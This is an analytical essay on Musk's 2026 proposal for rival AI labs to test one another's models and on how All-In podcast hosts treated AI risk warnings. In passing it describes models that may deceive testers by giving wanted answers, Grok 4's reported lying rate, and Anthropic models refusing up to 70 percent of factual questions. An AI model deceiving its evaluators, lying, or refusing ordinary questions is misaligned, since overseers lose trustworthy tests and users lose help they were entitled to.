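Musk compared his plan to the rating system for films. In the United States, however, a board of parents rates films, not rival studios. The board is part of the Classification and Rating Administration, which belongs to the studios' trade association. Raters cannot work in the film business, and the studios pay fees to submit their films. People from rival studios take part only in appeals, as members of the appeals board alongside representatives of the cinemas.

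Hollywood introduced film ratings in 1968 partly to keep government censors away, and Musk also wants the AI industry to police itself. But film ratings work because many cinemas refuse to show unrated films or to admit children to films rated unsuitable for them. Peer review of AI models would need similar enforcement, perhaps by cloud providers that declined to host models that rival companies had not reviewed.

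The film system is closer to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a frontier AI standards body that the industry would probably fund. Huamani reported that Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk also endorsed Hassabis's proposal in July, according to the summary accompanying the interview transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Such a body could employ its own testers, who would have no competing product to sell.

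### Trade secrets, antitrust law, China and enforcement

A company that lets rivals test an unreleased model shows them its capabilities before customers see them. The rivals could also train their own models on its answers. API access limits these risks because it doesn't expose the model's internal workings or training data, and the developer can cap the number of questions and forbid uses other than testing by contract. But reviewers who see only a model's answers will have trouble detecting deception, the fault Musk worries about most, because a deceptive model may give the answers its testers want.

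OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried a version of this. On August 27, 2025, they published the results of testing each other's models, according to *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Each company gave the other API access with some external safeguards relaxed, and each ran its own internal tests. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but it judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

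That is encouraging, but the two companies tested models that were already on the market. No launch depended on the results, so neither had much to gain by exaggerating. They began in early summer and published in late August, so the process took far longer than the week or two Musk proposed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that members don't share unreleased models with one another, and xAI was not a member.

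American antitrust law lets competitors cooperate on safety tests, but a promise to hold back a product until rivals approve it could count as restraint of trade. On September 18, four days after Musk spoke, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business over their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Musk's plan carries less antitrust risk than a coordinated slowdown, since each developer would still decide alone whether to release.

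Including Chinese companies is harder. Musk is right that a scheme without them would leave out some of the most capable developers. But Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security holes. Under Musk's plan, three or four Chinese companies could have used such a model before most American businesses could patch their software. Reviewers could test a version that refuses hacking requests, but then they could not find out how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. A more modest arrangement might have each country's companies review one another's models and share only methods and results across the border. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that experts thought a sweeping AI deal unlikely when Trump and Xi Jinping met the following week.

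Nothing in the plan would stop a company from releasing a model anyway. Musk's answer is that the company could be held liable. If a rival has publicly described a fault and somebody is later hurt by it, the developer can hardly tell a court that it did not know. This is a real deterrent for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot helping with a fraud, but a much weaker one for the catastrophe he has in mind, because there might be no courts left to hear the case. Bad publicity does not always delay a release either. xAI published a high rate of lying for Grok 4 and then released a version with a higher rate.

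### The charge about selling shares

Musk also accused his competitors of contradicting themselves. He told the hosts that people at OpenAI and Anthropic should be believed when they call their models extremely dangerous. But according to 澎湃新闻, he found it absurd that they would cite a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity and then ask investors how many shares they wanted, and he compared this to a crazy game of four-dimensional chess.

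Some of the details are inaccurate. The 10 percent figure probably comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had just said that, in his personal view, the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years was more than 10 percent. OpenAI was not offering shares to the public. Altman had recently said it would not list in 2026, partly for safety reasons. The charge did fit Anthropic, which was preparing an IPO to raise as much as $100 billion. The day before Musk spoke, Duprey (2026) reported in *Chamath Palihapitiya* that the host thought a researcher's warning of extinction could cause the IPO to fail. It went ahead in November and raised about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026).

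Warning people about a product while selling shares in it isn't necessarily hypocritical. A company that believes its product could be catastrophic ought to tell investors. A careful company can also argue that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it needs money to stay at the frontier and influence how others build it. But every competitor can make the same argument, and each new competitor speeds up the race. Musk told *The Economist* that founding OpenAI to counter Google had unintentionally accelerated AI, and that one could be sad about it or "join the club".

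Musk's own company, SpaceX, had gone public three months earlier, on June 12, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, after he had repeatedly put the chance of annihilation at up to 20 percent. Musk expects AI to bring in 99 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years, according to *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026). Days before the Summit, he predicted that AI would double the world economy, according to *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy* (Phillips, 2026).

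Musk might answer that his estimate has changed. Minton Beddoes asked him in July whether he still believed in a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots ending humanity. He had already said that the risk was "not zero", and he responded by talking about the heat death of the universe. According to the summary published with *Elon Musk on AI*, he stands by the old figure, but in the exchange itself he neither repeats nor withdraws it. At the Summit he joked that we are all going to die anyway, a line that TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) put in its headline.

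SpaceX also profits from Anthropic, the company Musk was criticizing. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, and the money Anthropic raised in November would cover more than five years of payments. The relationship seems to have begun before the Summit, because on July 9 Musk called Anthropic the leader in AI and said he "would never cut them off", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). At the Summit he said Anthropic was more careful about safety than OpenAI, but IBTimes UK reported that by November he was mocking its fears.

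The charge therefore applies to Musk at least as well as to Anthropic, and better than to OpenAI. He told the audience to believe Anthropic's warnings, but he is renting out the machines that could make them come true. If he doesn't believe the warnings himself, it is hard to see why he told the audience to.

### Outside auditors instead of rivals

No rival appears to have publicly accepted Musk's proposal by early December. Mark Zuckerberg wanted each company to make its own models safe, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, said market forces were enough. Musk could give competitors early access to the next Grok without waiting for them to agree to the proposal, much as Anthropic adopted the first step of Amodei's plan on its own.

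The government and the companies chose outside auditors instead of testing by rivals. On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) discusses in *What's In A Name?* Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

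An auditor has no rival model to promote, so it lacks the main reason to exaggerate a model's dangers, but it may want to keep the company as a client. Auditors of internal controls check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, while Musk's reviewers would test the model itself. A company that follows sound procedures could still release a model that helps people build weapons, and a rival's tests might catch that. The accord also leaves out the Chinese companies that Musk wanted to include. The two approaches could work together if an auditor repeated a company's test whenever that company claimed a rival's model was dangerous.

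## How the hosts treated Musk's warnings and other people's

Musk and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, have given similar odds of an AI catastrophe. Amodei said on Logan Bartlett's podcast in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization might be 10 to 25 percent, and Musk has given figures from 10 to 20 percent. The hosts nevertheless attacked Anthropic's warnings in episode after episode, and there is no known case of them attacking Musk's. Politeness may explain some of the difference, since Musk was their guest and Amodei was absent when they discussed him.

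The table compares whether the hosts challenged the probability, questioned the speaker's motives, used a label such as "doomer", or asked what policy should follow. "None known" is a weaker claim than "no", because the usual transcripts of Musk's interviews don't reliably separate the hosts' words from his.

| Warning | Probability | Motives | Label | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, September 2024 | Musk never justified it | None known | None known | Unclear |
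| Musk, September and October 2025 | No odds reported | None known | None known | None known |
| Musk, September 2026 | Unclear | None known | None known | Musk offered his own |
| Anthropic and AI safety groups, May 2025 | Challenged | Questioned by all four hosts | "Doomerism", "god complexes" | Discussed at length |
| Anthropic, October 2025 (Sacks on X) | Not addressed | Questioned | "Fear-mongering" | State regulation |
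| Anthropic, June 2026 | Unclear | Questioned | Unclear | Industry self-regulation |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, July 2026 | Unclear | Debated | Unclear | A slowdown |
| Amodei, August 2026 | Job forecasts challenged | Questioned | "AI Doomer Trap" | Discussed at length |

### What the hosts said to Musk

At the 2024 Summit, Musk gave odds of annihilation without explaining how it would happen, so the hosts can't have pressed him very hard. The best question they could have asked was why he had endorsed SB 1047's new rules for AI two weeks earlier, when he was now complaining about so many other rules. There is no clear evidence that anyone asked it.

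In 2025 the hosts sounded more like colleagues than interviewers. One of them suggested Grokipedia, and in October Calacanis vouched for Musk's story about Larry Page. The Singju Post's transcript of the Summit labels every host "Interviewer", so it doesn't show who asked what. Speak AI gives the October episode's title as "3 Years of X, OpenAI Lawsuit, Inside Twitter HQ, Grokipedia & The Future of Everything", which doesn't suggest any danger.

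Musk had more time to discuss AI risk in 2026. SmokingJoe's timestamps show more than 17 minutes between the start of his remarks on it and the next listed topic, Starship, so the hosts had time to ask some hard questions. For example, Musk had just mocked his competitors for warning of extinction while selling shares, though his own company had gone public in June. It is unclear whether a host pointed this out.

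According to its title, that video features Musk and Gwynne Shotwell on "AI Risks and Peer Review". Twenty-four days earlier, the show had published an episode about Amodei with "AI Doomer Trap" in the title. Musk and Amodei were both calling for outside testing of AI models before release.

### The May 2025 episode

The hosts explained their view of AI warnings most fully in an episode dated May 31, 2025, in All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* (2025). The "EA" in the title is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Speak's machine transcript, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, labels the speakers by number, but the hosts address one another by name often enough to show who is speaking.

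Amodei had just told the news site Axios that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Calacanis introduced this as a legitimate concern and asked whether a group with "a different agenda" was exaggerating it. He later said the group also fears that a superintelligence will kill humanity. He called this science fiction but said the chance was not zero, and added, "Elon has said this before." But he said the group had taken the idea to "almost like a certainty", and Sacks agreed.

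This is the clearest comparison any host made between Musk and the people they called doomers, but it is wrong about the odds. Three months earlier, Musk had told Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20 percent, which is much higher than "nonzero" suggests. Some researchers, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, do think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. But the episode was mainly about Anthropic, whose chief executive had given roughly the same odds as Musk.

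Sacks said he thought about existential risk "all the time" and that it was very hard to put a percentage on it. He then put the risk of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30 percent and said extinction was probably much less likely. Musk's estimate of the extinction risk was two thirds of Sacks's figure for China. No one in that exchange mentioned the discrepancy.

Sacks was right that a policy which reduces one risk can increase another. But comparing the sizes of the two risks doesn't settle what to do. That depends on how much a policy changes each risk and how bad each outcome would be, and Sacks gave no estimate of either. Suppose slowing AI down would cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4 and raise the chance of a Chinese victory from 30 percent to 40. Slowing down would be the better choice for anyone who thought extinction was more than ten times as bad as a Chinese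 victory.

He also objected that President Biden's AI rules would not have prevented the most extreme risks. That complaint is reasonable, but someone who took the risks seriously might conclude that the government needed stricter rules. When the conversation came back to unemployment, he called acting before the harm had appeared a "total power grab." Waiting can work for unemployment, because a government can respond once people start losing their jobs, but no government could respond after human extinction.

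### Where the four hosts differed

Palihapitiya said Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising and called this a smart business strategy. When Calacanis described the fear of superintelligence, Palihapitiya asked whether they believed it only when they were raising money.

Anthropic announced one large funding round in early March 2025 and the next in early September, so Amodei's interview at the end of May fell almost exactly between them. But the company had arranged a $2.5 billion credit line less than two weeks before the interview. Such coincidences are easy to find. If a company raises money every six months, two thirds of all dates fall within two months of a round, and so will about two thirds of its warnings, whatever the reason for them. Timing would count against Musk too, since he repeated his odds in Riyadh in October 2024 while xAI was reportedly in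 talks with investors.

Unlike Palihapitiya, Sacks thought the people at Anthropic believed what they said "all the time", although they might choose when to issue the press release. His complaint was political. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded Open Philanthropy, which funded many AI safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed much of that money, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder of Anthropic. Several of Biden's AI officials had gone to work for the company. Sacks concluded that this network wanted worldwide control of computing power, and that its members hated Trump and needed to be "Loomered", apparently a reference to the activist Laura Loomer, who has pressed Trump to fire officials she considers disloyal.

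Most of these connections are real. Sacks was out of date in saying that Karnofsky still handed out the money, but by then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, which makes the tie closer. The connections don't show that the warnings are false, and effective altruists were worrying about AI well before Anthropic existed and could profit from the worry. A similar diagram could include Musk. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has funded.

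Friedberg was more interested in economics. He argued that if AI lets one programmer produce twenty times as much software, each dollar spent on programmers earns more, so companies will spend more and create jobs. He expected costs to fall so far that people could live as well as they do now on 30 hours of work a week. This is close to Musk's "age of abundance", which helps explain why Friedberg might find Musk congenial. He questioned motives only in general terms, saying that a big social change leaves a vacuum, that people who think they are wiser than everyone else rush to fill it, and that "fear is a great way of getting into power". He did not discuss extinction in that exchange.

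Calacanis was the only one who kept defending part of the warning. He asked Friedberg and then Palihapitiya what would happen to people who drive for a living, and complained when neither answered. He also summed up the case against the doomers more harshly than anyone else did, saying that some of them were "useful idiots" or delusional people with "god complexes", and that companies and politicians were using them to make money and win elections.

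Palihapitiya ended his part of the argument by asking whether people should fear overregulation or autocomplete. He thought AI was then "an exceptionally good autocomplete" and not yet worth much fear. That was defensible for the models of May 2025, but Amodei and Musk were both talking about what later models would do.

### Anthropic and Amodei from October 2025 to August 2026

On October 14, 2025, Sacks replied on X to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about being afraid of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules for its own benefit, usually to keep out competitors. Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had supported a California transparency law, SB 53, that exempted businesses with less than $500 million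 in annual revenue. Such a law would do little to keep out startups, though it could still burden a mid-sized rival.

If supporting a law like SB 1047 is evidence of regulatory capture, Sacks's accusation fits his friend Musk at least as well as it fits Anthropic. In August 2024 Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Five days later Musk said California should probably pass it. He too ran an AI company large enough to afford the compliance costs.

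Amodei was again the target in the episode of June 19, 2026, which included a segment called "Claude psychoanalyzes its creator, Dario Amodei". A week earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). According to Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), the hosts discussed technology leaders who claim the moral authority to control progress. They said warnings about AI had helped large companies capture regulation, and wanted the industry to regulate itself.

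The hosts were more open-minded on July 31, after Anthropic and OpenAI published a letter calling for a slowdown. According to StationLM's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called* (2026), they debated whether the letter came from sincere concern or was another attempt at regulatory capture. That debate was still about the companies' motives, which don't determine whether the companies were right.

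The argument became personal in August. The investor Gavin Baker, a guest on episode 285, had made a claim about what Amodei had said of Anthropic's ambitions, and Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it, Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans line up for driving licenses. Amodei replied on X that Silicon Valley libertarians see all regulation as a drag on technology, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple and said it depended on the regulation.

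All-In's description of episode 286, released on August 21, invites listeners to join "as Dario Amodei responds to Gavin Baker", but Amodei wasn't a guest. The hosts discussed what he had written. According to Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a machine-made summary that rarely identifies which host is speaking, they disputed Amodei's claim that his messages about AI were balanced. They brought up his forecasts of job losses and said Anthropic had designed studies to make headlines. They also cited Britain's AI safety institute for the view that one of these studies was highly contrived. Criticism of a study's design is more useful than speculation about motives, because other researchers can check it.

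The hosts also gave practical reasons for their hostility. They said doomerism had caused a "datacenter panic", in which the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had issued orders limiting new data centers, and that heavy regulation would give China the lead. They evidently cared about tone as well as policy, since they were kinder to Sam Altman, who backed a similar regulator. The summary credits him with admitting that he had been too negative about jobs.

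The hosts objected mainly to a proposed body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' regulator, which answers to the government. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks led this discussion and argued that such a body would protect established companies. The alternative was a system like Hollywood's film ratings, with no reporting to the government, and the hosts cited Musk as preferring that model to FINRA's.

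This made Musk's position sound simpler than it was. He had also endorsed Demis Hassabis's FINRA-style standards body, and Musk's own July plan had kept the government as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Musk's plan and the one the hosts disliked would both have companies examine competitors' models before release, and they differ mainly in how soon the government gets involved.

### Jensen Huang and the days around the 2026 Summit

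Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the hosts a more agreeable message when they interviewed him earlier in 2026. The episode description, reproduced in LanguaTalk's *Jensen Huang LIVE*, presented doom as a public relations problem, listing about four minutes on "AI's PR crisis, refuting doomer narratives, Anthropic's comms mistakes".

According to 澎湃新闻, Huang said at the Summit in September that AI safety was first an engineering problem, and that the industry should concentrate on building the technology safely rather than simply slow down. But engineering takes time, and Amodei wanted a slower pace so that safety work could catch up. The two men disagree about whether it is already keeping up, and calling safety an engineering problem doesn't answer that.

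Huang also has a strong financial interest in the answer, since a slowdown could greatly reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because they might help Anthropic raise money should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason. It is unclear whether the hosts raised this with him.

By the evening before his interview, Musk had told his followers that Amodei was right. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Wheatley (2026) treated this as support for the slowdown, though Musk later said he agreed only about the danger. Either way, it was awkward for the hosts, who were Musk's friends and had for more than a year attributed Amodei's warnings to his need for money, his politics or his wish to control the industry.

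It is unclear how the hosts dealt with this. Palihapitiya said a researcher's warning could sink Anthropic's share offering, but his remark was about how investors might react, so it doesn't show whether he believed the warning. No host is known to have called Musk a doomer or to have withdrawn the label from Amodei.

### Possible explanations

Politeness explains some of the difference, since people seldom accuse a guest of having a god complex. But the hosts were mild about Musk even when he wasn't there. In May 2025 Calacanis used him as the example of a reasonable level of worry, and in August 2026 the hosts cited him as an authority on regulation. An interview with Amodei is the obvious comparison, but he was absent from every episode in which they attacked him.

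Policy is a better explanation for 2026. The hosts wanted the industry to regulate itself, and Musk was offering peer review as a way to do it, while Amodei also wanted binding rules. Policy explains the earlier period less well, because Musk still backed government regulation in 2024 and did not publicly propose peer review until more than a year after Calacanis put him on the reasonable side.

Musk's optimism probably helped too, since he presents the danger as the smaller part of a mostly wonderful future. Amodei did the same in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The hosts seem to have given him little credit for his optimism, perhaps because his warnings get more attention, or because Musk tends to joke about his own.

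Politics was also a factor. When Sacks attacked Biden's former officials in May 2025, he was running AI policy for Trump, Biden's successor, and he said he wanted Republicans to know who was behind the safety groups. That July the podcast co-hosted the Washington event at which Trump presented his AI plan. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, called the event a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy". The criticism is fair, because listeners were hearing an official's case against his opponents presented as a chat among friends.

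Politics could also explain the friendly treatment, since Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump. But friendship better explains why the hosts were still friendly when they interviewed him in September 2025, after he had fallen out with Trump that June and threatened to start a rival party. Their investments may also have mattered, at least for Sacks, who had put money into SpaceX. The hosts could have gone easy on Musk without meaning to. They had known him for years and may have taken his good faith for granted, which they did not do for Amodei.
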